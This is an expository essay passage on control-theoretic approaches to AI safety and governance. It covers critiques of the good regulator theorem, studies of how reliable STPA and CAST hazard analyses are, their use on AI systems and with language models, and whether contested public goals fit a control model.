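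To prove this, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes brings about one outcome and sometimes another. Shifting some probability to whichever outcome is already more common overall would make the outcomes more predictable, so the regulator is not optimal. An optimal regulator's responses to a given state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and it can use just one of them without making the outcomes less predictable.

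In this theorem, being a "model" means only that the system's state determines the response. A heater that turns on when a room is cold, and off when it is warm or hot, meets the definition, even though its being off doesn't show whether the room is warm or hot. A regulator that always does the same thing also meets it, if that is optimal. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, but these are more complex than necessary. Low entropy also doesn't imply safety, because a regulator that causes the same disaster every time has an entropy of zero.

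Later writers have bluntly criticized the gap between the good regulator paper's title and its proof. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth says the original paper's title and summary may be the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) describes the theorem's premises as very unlikely to hold in practice.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the good regulator theorem with fewer assumptions. It calls an agent a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable conditions that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. An observer can always interpret such an agent's internal states as beliefs about its environment that it updates consistently in response to sensory input. But these beliefs may be trivial, and they depend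 partly on how the observer chooses to describe the agent. The proof covers deterministic systems that change in discrete steps.

Chin and colleagues cite the 1970 theorem when they say a decision-maker needs a good model of its environment. This is sound advice, but Leveson's accident cases support it better than the theorem does. How much overseers need to understand depends on what they have to decide. They can cut off an agent's network access with little knowledge of how the agent works, but they need to know a great deal to decide whether to trust its research.

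### How well STPA works on AI

STPA, the hazard analysis built on Leveson's accident model, does not depend on either theorem, so the evidence for it has to come from use. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) tried it on three AI systems that work in very different ways.

| System | Type of AI | Sources of information |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning of sepsis in premature babies, Netherlands | Linear regression | A meeting with the developer and data scientist, and a published paper |
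| Automatic insulin doses for diabetics, Canada | Reinforcement learning | Monthly meetings with two researchers over eight months |
| Image generation for video storyboards | Generative model | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants |

Rismani carried out the analyses and checked the hazards against the literature and with experts, and her co-authors reviewed them. The four steps worked on all three systems, but the team had to adapt them. The team added losses such as privacy, creativity and diversity to the usual deaths and injuries. It also found that an AI system's place in the control structure could change. For example, the sepsis alarm supports a doctor's decision if the doctor may ignore it, but becomes a controller if the hospital requires doctors to follow it.

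One hazard was that a doctor would misunderstand the sepsis alarm and misdiagnose a baby. An audit of the algorithm alone could find its accuracy acceptable and miss this hazard. The team also found losses that arise when retraining or wider use changes a system faster than its safeguards change. An analysis that treats a system's abilities as fixed would not normally consider these losses.

The study is good evidence that STPA can be used on AI, but weaker evidence that it finds the right hazards. Rismani and colleagues did not compare their results with those of another method or with later accidents, and none of the systems they studied was an autonomous agent. They stress that the results depend on the analysts' values and choices about what to include. Dobbe was also an early advocate of this approach to AI.

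Comparisons outside AI suggest that STPA is thorough but not very consistent. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) compared it with two other systems-based methods. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and validity, with no significant differences between them. The reliability test measured whether the same analysts reached the same results when they repeated the analysis.

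*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, by Hulme and Stanton, examined how well different analysts agree when they use CAST, the related method for investigating past accidents. The thirty experts agreed with one another significantly more when using CAST than when using two rival methods, although the correlations were still weak to moderate.

*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) identifies a likely source of disagreement. Analysts with different perspectives draw different control structures, and the rest of the analysis depends on the structure they draw. The paper proposes fixed modelling steps to reduce this variation but does not test whether they make analysts agree.

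Rismani and colleagues recommend using several analysts with different backgrounds and comparing their lists. Dallat and Salmon's *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System* gives some support for this, using another method. Individual participants did poorly, but their combined results were much more valid, and experts judged that some of the apparent false alarms could be real risks. If five analysts each independently found 40% of the hazards, together they would find about 92%. Analysts with the same training and documents would overlap more, so together they would find fewer hazards.

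STPA takes little work compared with dealing with a serious accident, but a lot for a company that updates its software every week. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found several defects. Google itself estimated in hindsight that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) found more hazards with an extended version of STPA, but that version was more complex and took longer.

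Language models can do much of the work of listing hazards. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o to analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. The model listed 1,159 hazards for less than two dollars, and the researchers and the model merged these into 50. One hazard the researchers say they would otherwise have missed was that the app might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions. People still had to judge which hazards mattered.

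The choice of language model makes a large difference to the results. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), five older models applied STPA to a car's emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. Claude Sonnet 4 listed an average of 183 unsafe control actions per system and GPT-4o listed 45. Repeated runs of the other four models mostly gave similar totals, so running one model again would not show how much another might add. A longer list isn't necessarily better, since it may split the same danger into more entries.

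### Institutions with contested goals

One objection to the control reading is that public institutions, unlike thermostats, have no single fixed target. Members of a parliament disagree about what the target should be. Some may want faster AI development, others protection for jobs. They also bargain, persuade one another and change their minds, which is hard to describe with arrows for commands and feedback. Rismani and colleagues accept part of the objection. They say that STPA captures collaborative decisions and social influence badly, and that people disagree far more about what counts as harm from AI than about whether a plane crash is bad.

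Defenders can reply that Leveson built STAMP for organisations and included managers, regulators and legislatures from the start. Her model also uses safety constraints, which leave more room for disagreement than a thermostat's set point. Legislators who want opposite things from AI could still agree that a developer must be able to stop its own agents within an hour. As the essay based on her work explains, a safety controller only has to apply enough constraints to keep the process safe, without dictating everything that happens.

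The reply works for limits that most people accept. It doesn't help when people dispute whether lost jobs should count as a loss. Rismani and colleagues argue that STPA at least makes the dispute visible, because analysts have to list the losses first, and others can then challenge what is missing. This is useful only if the people affected can see the list.

Leveson would prefer company management to take responsibility for safety, with government stepping in if companies are unwilling or unable to do so. This preference is a political judgement, and someone who distrusts AI companies' incentives could accept all her control diagrams and still want the government to act first.

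A changing target is not always a fault. Chin and colleagues consider the ability to revise goals part of being in control, and they count regular elections among the ways a democracy corrects its mistakes. The public may be exercising control if voters elect a government that relaxes the rules on AI, but losing it if developers obtain the same change through private meetings. A control diagram would show the same new limit in both cases, so investigators would have to find out who took part in the decision and where their information came from.
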